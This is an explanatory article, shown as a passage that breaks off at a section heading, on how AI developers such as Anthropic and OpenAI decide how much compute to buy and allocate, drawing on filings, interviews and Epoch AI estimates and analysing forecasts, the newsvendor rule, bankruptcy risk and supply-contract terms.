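# How AI companies govern their compute budgets and scaling decisions

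## What AI companies buy compute for, and who takes part in the decisions

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. It is usually the largest expense for developers of the most advanced models, and its supply limits how fast they can build new models and how many customers they can serve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI.

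AI companies commit large sums to compute well before they know how much revenue it will bring in. To produce a finished model, they have to decide how much capacity to acquire, how to divide it, which training run to start, and when to stop one. Different people take part in each decision, and they sometimes want different things.

### How companies count compute

Engineers measure compute in chips and arithmetic operations, power companies in watts, and finance departments in dollars. The usual chip for comparison is the H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. Companies also use newer Nvidia chips and chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP used in a training run measures its size. Gigawatts measure the electrical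 power a data centre can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026).

GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how the units connect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2, all within those ranges, the sum runs:

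70,000 chips × 24 hours × 120 days ≈ 202 million chip-hours

202 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $400 million

Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the chip's speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training, but no real run keeps every chip busy all the time. If we assume, for illustration, that the chips average 40% of the rated speed, the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

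The estimated cost of the run ranges from $130 million, with all three inputs at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges, to $1.2 billion, with all three at the top. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but an outsider's estimate of what a training run costs is still rough.

Gigawatts need a different conversion from FLOP because they measure the capacity a company has at a given moment, rather than the computation it has used. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts. That is roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, averaged over old and new chips. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, put OpenAI's plans at about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, or about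 $47 billion per gigawatt.

### Training, inference and experiments

Training produces or improves a model. It includes the long initial run, in which the model learns from large amounts of text and other data, and later reinforcement-learning runs, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Inference is running the finished model, either to answer customers or to do work inside the company. Experiments are trial runs, mostly smaller, that researchers use to test ideas and look for faults before starting a large run.

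Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of models OpenAI released around 2024 made up a minority of the company's $5 billion in research and development compute spending that year. Documents that OpenAI showed to investors in 2024 listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and research compute that Epoch AI puts at about $2 billion. Epoch AI combines training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from Epoch AI, reports the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Spending also overstates how many calculations the experiments perform. Chips sit idle between trial runs or while someone looks for a bug, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run.

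Anthropic's more recent accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not publish this split.

These categories overlap. When a researcher uses a finished model to write code for an experiment, the computation is inference but the purpose is research, so a company can change its apparent balance between products and research by relabeling such use. This kind of use is growing fast. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (models that write and run software with little supervision) was doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of the hardware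 can also move from one use to another, so buying capacity does not determine how it will be used. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

### Why capacity takes years to arrive

A company that wants more compute needs chips, a building to put them in and electricity to run them, and any of these can delay the other two.

Most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at one manufacturer, TSMC. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that factories elsewhere, including in the United States, may not reduce this dependence much in the foreseeable future. Anthropic also has to compete for chips with richer companies, some of which design their own.

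The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that draws on satellite images and permits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to gigawatt scale in 12 months, the shortest timeline among the five gigawatt-scale sites that Quartz expected to open in 2026.

Electricity is harder to get quickly. Anthropic's prospectus lists permits, lawsuits and supply-chain problems among the things that can delay a grid connection, according to UA.News's *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). IBTimes UK reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) that the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Some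 developers look for their own supply. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify the report, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

A company therefore serves this year's customers with machines it ordered earlier, based on a forecast of their demand. Anthropic links its good revenue per dollar of compute in mid-2026 to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has already arranged more for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Ordering too little is expensive because compute bought at short notice typically costs more per unit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to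 $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to those purchases. Many contracts also require payment whether or not the buyer uses the capacity, so a company that orders too much pays for idle machines.

Because of lead times, the capacity a company orders now also limits the size of the models it can train later. When Epoch AI introduced its data-centre database, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.7 gigawatts at the average ratio above. A company that has not ordered that much capacity in time cannot start such a run.

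### Who takes part

The chief executive usually decides how much compute to aim for. The head of infrastructure negotiates for chips and sites, the finance chief finds the money, and the board approves or refuses the largest commitments. At OpenAI in late 2025, the central figure was Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, who according to Goldman turned chief executive Sam Altman's plans into contracts. Peter Hoeschele, who led the team for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, reported to Brockman. Hoeschele recalled repeatedly asking, three years earlier, how much compute the company would really need; Brockman consistently argued for more. At Anthropic, the finance chief, Krishna Rao, spoke publicly about an October 2025 deal that gave the company access to up to a million Google chips, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic plans to secure up to one million Google TPUs by 2026*.

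Suppliers also influence these decisions, since they can refuse or delay orders, or attach terms to them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models, buy its products and hold shares in it, but they also develop competing models. Anthropic tells investors that these companies could put their own need for compute first, and that they may learn about its strategy from what it orders.

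Companies have to divide their computing capacity among competing uses. Product managers want machines for customers, the chief scientist wants them for training and experiments, and safety researchers need a share for their own tests. The finance chief can see that only some of these uses will bring in money soon. Brockman's answer at OpenAI was a group called Scaling, formed after he returned from leave in November 2024, which combined the engineers who trained models with those who ran them for users. The group handles the technical management of both, but this structure does not show which gets priority when they compete for capacity. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides either.

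Scientists have more say in which training run to start. The chief scientist and the research leads propose a design, infrastructure engineers work out which machines can run it, and the chief executive normally has a view on the largest runs because they take compute from other work. Anthropic warns investors that a run may take weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail.

A company may stop a training run for engineering reasons, such as disappointing results or broken hardware, or for safety reasons. Safety decisions involve the safety staff who test the model, the chief executive and sometimes a board committee. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, to pace training and deployment for "as long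 as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. The company could change this promise more easily than a rule that someone else can enforce.

### The companies and their owners

In early December 2026 the main Western developers work in quite different corporate settings, which affects who can overrule whom.

OpenAI, once a nonprofit, reorganised in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It has put off its stock-market listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and is listed on Nasdaq; a trust elects four of its seven directors, and its co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn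 valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The laboratories at Google, Meta and Microsoft are part of listed companies with large earnings from other businesses, so they compete for compute with the rest of the company and, at Google and Microsoft, with cloud customers. xAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which listed in June 2026 and rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

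### What outsiders can know

Companies publish little about how they make these decisions, and the available sources differ a good deal in reliability.

Securities filings are the most reliable of the available sources, because a company that misstates an important fact in a prospectus is liable to investors who relied on it when they bought. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states, and a company can omit information for a long time. Anthropic's table of contractual obligations was blank in its first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public version of 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The company gave a total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November. Filings also tend to reveal more about sums owed than about debates inside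 the company.

Press summaries of filings also introduce errors. Forlini reports that Anthropic signed $417 billion of compute agreements on 31 December 2025. Tom's Hardware, using the same prospectus, reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were about $55 billion at the end of that year. The smaller figure excludes equipment leases, but these probably explain only part of the gap.

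Sworn testimony can reveal what filings leave out, because lying under oath is a crime and courts can demand documents. In October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and acknowledged that a memo about Greg Brockman existed. The judge ordered him to hand it over. Such testimony establishes that a document exists and what the witness believed, but not that the allegations are true. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that they were untrue.

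Interviews show how executives reason, or how they want to be seen to reason. Brockman told Goldman that with ten times the compute, OpenAI might earn nearly ten times the revenue. He may well believe this, but he was raising money and signing deals with suppliers at the time, and he risked little by being wrong.

Leaked figures vary most in reliability. The OpenAI spending figures for 2024 come from investor documents of September that year, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI found the figures plausible when it checked them against OpenAI's revenue and reported losses, but it warns against treating them as completely reliable. A later leak can be checked against a public filing. In September 2026 Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential prospectus. Its report, which CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), gave $161.2 billion for leases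 with the chipmaker Broadcom and $110 billion for Amazon. The filing, made public a month later, had the same two figures, but the amount for Microsoft had grown from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and the amount for Musk's company from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. The leak appears to have been accurate when Reuters saw it but out of date within weeks.

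## How a company decides how much capacity to buy

AI companies keep the spreadsheets behind their compute orders private, but interviews with executives and Anthropic's prospectus show the main steps. A company forecasts what its customers and researchers will need, works out how much capacity that requires in each future year, compares the cost of buying too little with the cost of buying too much, and sets a target. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI say demand exceeds supply, but they disagree about how much to risk on the shortage continuing.

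### From a revenue forecast to gigawatts

The forecast usually begins with revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year, from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, according to Amodei in The Decoder. The company forecasts $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Some of its contracts run well beyond 2028. Commenting on Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon, Corey Quinn, chief cloud economist at the software company Duckbill, compared planning beyond three or four years to "throwing darts in the dark", as Mint's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports.

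Research has no customers whose orders a company can count, so management has to choose how much compute to set aside for it. In February 2026 Amodei described a simplified version of the calculation to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, half of the compute goes to research and half to inference, each dollar of inference supports three dollars of revenue, and a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. He stressed that these were round numbers and not Anthropic's accounts. A company that expected $60 billion of revenue in 2028 could use them like this:

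$60 billion of revenue ÷ 3 = $20 billion of inference

$20 billion of inference + $20 billion of research = $40 billion of compute

$40 billion ÷ $12.5 billion per gigawatt = 3.2 gigawatts

The capacity a company needs depends on efficiency as well as sales. If better software let each dollar of inference support four dollars of revenue, the same company would need only 2.4 gigawatts. It has to repeat the calculation for every year in which new capacity could arrive.

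### Weighing too little against too much

A company needs more than a single forecast to set an order, because ordering too little capacity and ordering too much cost different amounts. Operations researchers use a standard rule for this, called the newsvendor rule after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The rule uses Cu, the profit a company loses on each unit of capacity it lacks, and Co, the loss on each unit that sits idle.

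Suppose the company is considering one more unit. If p is the probability that demand will fall below capacity, the extra unit has a probability p of sitting idle and losing Co, and a probability 1 − p of earning Cu. Buying it makes sense as long as (1 − p) × Cu is larger than p × Co. The company should therefore stop where the two are equal, which is where:

Probability that demand falls below capacity = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

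Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and earns 1.8 when customers use it. The company then misses out on 0.8 in profit for each unit it is short (Cu). If an idle unit is worth nothing, the company loses 1 on each unit it doesn't use (Co). The ratio Cu ÷ (Cu + Co) is 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 0.44, so the company should buy until it has a 44% chance of ending up with too much. If it can resell idle capacity for 0.6 a unit, Co falls to 0.4 and the ratio rises to 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 0.67.

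If, for example, demand is equally likely to land anywhere between 2 and 8 gigawatts, the company should buy about 4.7 gigawatts without resale, slightly less than the midpoint of its forecast, and 6 gigawatts with resale.

Cu is hard to estimate, even with a prospectus. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $2.07 per dollar of compute, which gives a ratio of 0.52 with no resale. But that average includes spending on research machines. Serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion according to IBTimes UK. Each dollar spent on serving them therefore brought in at least $6.70, which gives a ratio of at least 0.85. Neither ratio is quite right for the next machine, because current sales depend on past research and companies have other costs. But a planner who expects the next machine to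 go to paying customers will order far more than one who expects research to take its usual share.

A shortage also doesn't have to mean a lost sale. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists what Anthropic can do when it runs out of compute: limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere. It chose to buy in the third quarter. When a company can buy late, it loses at most the premium it pays on each missing unit. If a late unit costs 1.5 instead of 1, Cu falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the ratio from 0.44 to 0.33, so a company confident of finding late capacity should order less in advance.

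### Shortages, rivals and bankruptcy

Late purchases are unreliable because AI companies tend to run short at the same time. When a new kind of product takes off, they all look for spare machines, the premium rises, and there may be nothing to buy. When demand disappoints, a company that ordered 6 gigawatts expecting to resell the surplus at 0.6 may find every other buyer trying to sell too, which pushes the price down. The newsvendor rule treats the late-purchase premium and the resale price as fixed, but both are least dependable when a company needs to buy or sell.

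Resale value also depends on the chip. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* relays his view from Fortune. Cheaper specialised chips may therefore have a higher Co.

Competition can raise the cost of buying too little. A customer whom one company turns away may sign with a rival and stay there, so a missing unit can cost several years of profit. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman suggested at a 2026 conference that if the leading laboratories' models keep improving at about the same pace, the one with the most compute will win. This would justify a very large order, but it would justify the same order at every rival, and prices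 may fall if they all expand. If a unit earns 1.3 instead of 1.8, the ratio without resale drops to 0.23.

The rule's most serious omission is the risk of bankruptcy. It maximises average profit, which suits a newsagent who can order again tomorrow, but a company that orders several years of capacity at once may not survive a bad outcome. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and that the company warns slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Kahn (2026) points to the same mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noting that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

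### Amodei's argument about being a year early

Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more compute, given his hunch that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be only one to three years away. Amodei's main argument was the risk of bankruptcy. He was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon revenue would follow. Even if a system could discover cures, they would still have to go through manufacturing, trials and regulatory approval. He thought the delay between the technology and trillions of dollars in revenue might be one or two years, and he could imagine it taking five.

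He then worked through an example order. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualised revenue (its current pace projected over a full year). Tenfold growth each year would take that to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this forecast could commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. The table shows the company's position on the first day under different outcomes.

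| What happens | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Annual compute bill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | none |
| Revenue falls a little short | $800 billion | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| Revenue grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $1,000 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold growth arrives a year late | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $900 billion |

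Amodei said that the buyer would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue, and that no hedge could prevent it. This is the weakest of his cases, because if revenue were still growing fivefold a year, it would close a $200 billion gap in under two months, and lenders might well cover the gap until then. The company would fail if growth had stopped, or if lenders took the shortfall as a sign that growth was about to stop.

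The case of a one-year delay is much stronger. Revenue would climb from $100 billion to $1 trillion during the year and average about $390 billion, so the company would be roughly $610 billion short even if it spent all its revenue on compute. If it had committed to $300 billion a year, the smaller figure Amodei used for comparison, it would have been about $56 billion short before revenue caught up. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That would cover the $56 billion shortfall but not the $610 billion one.

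Patel objected that systems that capable could do AI research themselves, so a company would always have a use for more machines, and that a rival might buy the trillion dollars' worth. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns because model performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so going from $300 billion to $1 trillion a year improves performance less than the price suggests. He added that the rival might go bankrupt first. How convincing this is depends on how much a small lead in capability is worth. If a small lead brings most of the market, as Brockman's argument implies, revenue may not have diminishing returns even though model performance does.

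Amodei also claimed that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool. He gave this as an impression, without evidence, and those companies compete with his for customers and investors.

He did explain what happens to surplus machines, which matters for Co. In his simplified model, a company pays $100 billion for compute, uses half to earn $150 billion and half for research, and makes a $50 billion profit. If customers use only $30 billion of the compute, revenue falls to $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but its researchers get $70 billion of compute instead of $50 billion. If customers use $65 billion, profit almost doubles to $95 billion and research shrinks to $35 billion. On his account, profit in this industry mostly shows that a company underestimated demand. A surplus therefore has some value inside the company even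 when nobody will rent it, but the better models it produces come later, while the company has to pay the data-centre owner now.

Events in 2026 have so far supported both sides. Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised, which put it ahead of the tenfold path that Amodei had thought too risky to plan for. The company ran out of capacity, and it admits in its prospectus that "we have significantly underestimated our compute requirements" in the past and that this held back both products and their release, Mint reports. But quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and 47% a quarter compounds to a little under fivefold a year, a pace at which the trillion-dollar buyer would go bankrupt. The capacity shortage may explain part of the slowdown.

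Anthropic has since become a much bolder buyer. Infobae reports that $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic can make those payments and pay its staff from revenue only if its revenue keeps growing.

### OpenAI's argument that compute produces revenue

OpenAI's executives see buying too little capacity as a greater danger than buying too much. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who has reportedly disagreed with Altman about the pace of spending, set out its public case in January 2026. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Revenue per gigawatt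 stayed close to $10 billion in all three years. Friar concludes that more compute in those years would have brought customers and revenue faster.

The figures fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if it were wrong. Any two quantities that triple every year will keep a constant ratio, and there are only three observations. Higher revenue can also lead to more compute, since investors and suppliers extend more capacity to a company whose sales are growing. Friar herself says that revenue "funds the next wave of compute". Better models could also be increasing both.

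The ratio can change a great deal, as it did at Anthropic. The company's compute spending roughly quadrupled, from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a partisan site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, because chips and prices change, but only an enormous fall in prices could explain that difference. More of Anthropic's growth must have come from customers paying more for each unit of work, from greater efficiency, or from using a larger share of its machines to serve customers.

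The evidence that compute limits revenue is stronger when a company is already turning work away. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said OpenAI was so short of compute that it had to concentrate on fewer products. It cancelled Sora, its video generator. Anthropic's purchases in the third quarter are similar evidence, since a company does not pay a large premium for machines it has no use for.

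Those purchases also show why extra revenue may not be worth having. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, and it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. Even if that compute produced all the new revenue, it brought in only about $1.08 for each dollar spent on it, before any other costs. The company may have had good reasons to accept this, such as keeping customers who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. But Brockman's claim that ten times the compute might bring nearly ten times the revenue does not account for the price of that compute. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

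A proper test would compare revenue when capacity arrived early with revenue when it arrived late, using cases where the timing was unrelated to demand, such as a delayed grid connection. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have the records to do this. Without such a test, the evidence supports a narrow version of Friar's claim, that a company with customers waiting can sell more if it gets more machines. It does not show that there will be enough demand in 2029 for the machines ordered today.

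Friar's post also partly answers Amodei. She writes that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals" and structures its contracts for flexibility. A company that orders in stages makes several smaller bets and can apply what it learns from each one to the next. The protection this gives depends on how many of the later stages the company can still refuse.

### OpenAI's changing targets

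OpenAI's published and leaked spending totals have moved up and down since 2025, but they cover different periods and different costs.

| When stated | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | To 2029 | About 10 gigawatts of data centres, built by a consortium that includes OpenAI |
| Late 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | About eight years | About 30 gigawatts of capacity |
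| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | "Compute" |
| 2026, unconfirmed | About $750 billion | To 2030 | Scope unclear |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |

The oldest figure is for the Stargate project, which Friar discussed with Goldman Sachs. The $1.4 trillion figure comes from Fortune (2025), when OpenAI reportedly earned about $13 billion a year. Altman gave the eight-year period in a post on X in November 2025. The February and July figures come from Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI gave investors the February figure of $600 billion as a more moderate target. The Financial Times found the July figure of $856 billion in a presentation that OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal, where a large number may have helped persuade the other side.

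Much of the apparent cut in February came from the shorter period. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over five years, which is very close to the July figure. The match could be a coincidence, because actual spending would be uneven and the $1.4 trillion may include construction that partners pay for. Still, there is little sign that OpenAI's ambitions shrank for long. Stan notes that part of the 43% rise between February and July may also come from adding infrastructure to the definition.

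The July presentation projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year. It also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it generated over the five years, down from the $305 billion projected in May. Planned spending and cash needs can move in opposite directions because partners finance much of the construction. The cash figure therefore understates what OpenAI and its suppliers together could lose if demand falls short.

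Another unconfirmed figure, a projection that OpenAI will spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028 alone, would help explain why the totals are so large. After the roughly $50 billion budgeted for 2026, the July plan leaves an average of about $200 billion a year for 2027 to 2030. Research at $121 billion a year would take about 60% of that average, somewhat more than the half in Amodei's example. If the projection is right, most of OpenAI's compute in 2028 would not directly serve customers, and the company would rely on later models to pay for it.

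### How Google, Meta and Microsoft set their budgets

The large listed companies start from the cash that their existing businesses produce. Each year the finance chief gives investors an estimate of spending on buildings and equipment, then revises it with the quarterly results. Annual reports from three of these companies show that they generated more than twice as much cash as they spent on such investments as the AI build-out accelerated. In 2024 Google's parent, Alphabet, generated $125 billion of cash from operations and made $53 billion of capital expenditures. Meta generated $91 billion and spent $39 billion. In the year to June 2025 Microsoft generated $136 billion and spent $65 billion on property and equipment. A company in this position can use its advertising or software profits to cover the cost of misjudging demand by a year.

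This removes most of the bankruptcy problem and leaves something closer to the newsvendor rule. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Google could put spare infrastructure to other uses. In the rule's terms, he was claiming that Cu, the cost of buying too little, was high and Co, the cost of buying too much, was low. Mark Zuckerberg similarly said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the higher risk for Meta.

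Microsoft secures land and buildings early because they last for decades and take longest to arrange. Chips have shorter lives, so it buys them later, when it knows more about what customers have contracted for. This limits the cost of a wrong forecast, but it did not prevent a shortage. Amy Hood, the finance chief, told investors in October 2025 that she had expected supply to catch up with demand, but that it had not.

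Companies that fund data centres from operating cash still face limits. Money spent on data centres is unavailable for dividends and share buybacks, and the companies also borrow. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. If Meta builds too much, it has a weaker fallback than Google and Microsoft, which already rent computing power to outside customers and can offer them surplus machines. Zuckerberg has said that Meta can use the extra capacity to improve its advertising and recommendations, or slow down construction until it grows into what it has.

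## What supply contracts commit a company to

A company that owns its data centres can slow construction if demand falls short. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their capacity from other companies, so how much they can slow down depends on the contracts they have signed. Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest public record of such contracts. Most of them require Anthropic to pay for years regardless of demand. Anthropic can cancel some at short notice, but the supplier can also cancel the largest of these.

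### Renting, leasing, designing and owning

The simplest way to get capacity is to rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon, which owns the building and the chips. A customer who pays by the hour can stop at any time, leaving the provider to bear the cost of idle machines. Committing to a minimum spend usually gets the customer a lower price and a firmer claim on machines, but the customer must pay that minimum even if the machines sit idle.

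A company can also lease chips or a whole site for its own use. UA.News reports that Anthropic has begun doing this under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners supply the land and power and run the data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. This makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud providers that compete with it, but it owes rent even if it has no work for the chips.

The owner of leased chips faces a different risk, that the tenant will stop paying. In a $63 billion deal from October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the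 equipment sold for $25 billion, Broadcom would pay $11.25 billion and the new company's backers would lose the other $13.75 billion. Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion this way.

OpenAI wanted to own data centres but ended up designing them. After the Stargate announcement in January 2025, its employees looked for sites, and executives discussed a separate company that would build data centres and lease them back to OpenAI. But lenders wanted much more from OpenAI than from a tenant with better credit, such as Oracle. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts together, reportedly sharing both cost overruns and savings. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* relays this account from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information.

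OpenAI had also hoped to build a one-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, for itself, but SoftBank, its main Stargate partner, wanted to own it. In January 2026 each company put $500 million into SB Energy, which will build and operate the site. SoftBank's side owns the project, while OpenAI controls the design, including the cooling, the power equipment and how the chips connect. OpenAI can therefore choose the hardware without paying for the building up front. It probably still bears much of the cost of idle machines, because a tenant normally owes rent on an empty data centre. As an investor in SB Energy, it would also share the owner's losses.

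A company that owns its site bears the whole cost of idle capacity, but it can rent out the machines or stop building without a supplier's consent. SpaceX trains its own models at its Colossus data centres and sells some of the capacity to Anthropic. OpenAI owned no data centres in early 2026.

### Minimums, notice periods and delivery conditions

In a strict take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google instead set a minimum spend, which is slightly looser. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends only $80 billion, it must pay Amazon the other $30 billion. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* calls this a true-up provision. A ten-year minimum lets the buyer offset a year of low spending by spending more later, unless the contract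 also sets yearly minimums.

Termination clauses determine who can end a contract, for what reasons and with how much notice. Delivery conditions protect a buyer from paying for machines that do not arrive. Tom's Hardware compiled these terms from Anthropic's October prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
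| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | For an unfixed material breach, or for capacity Microsoft does not deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
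| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | For missed delivery or availability targets, or an unfixed material breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | For missed delivery or an unfixed material breach; $34.9 billion also depends on Lambda leasing a building in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | If AMD commits a material breach and does not fix it |
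| Google and others | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, get paid only after they deliver. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. These terms protect Anthropic if a supplier is late, but not if the supplier delivers on time and Anthropic's customers have left.

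A late delivery can also hurt Anthropic even if it owes nothing, because it may have to turn customers away. Some of its suppliers rely on borrowed money to buy chips and pay for construction. If they can no longer borrow, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to the prospectus, as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

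### The contract that either side can cancel

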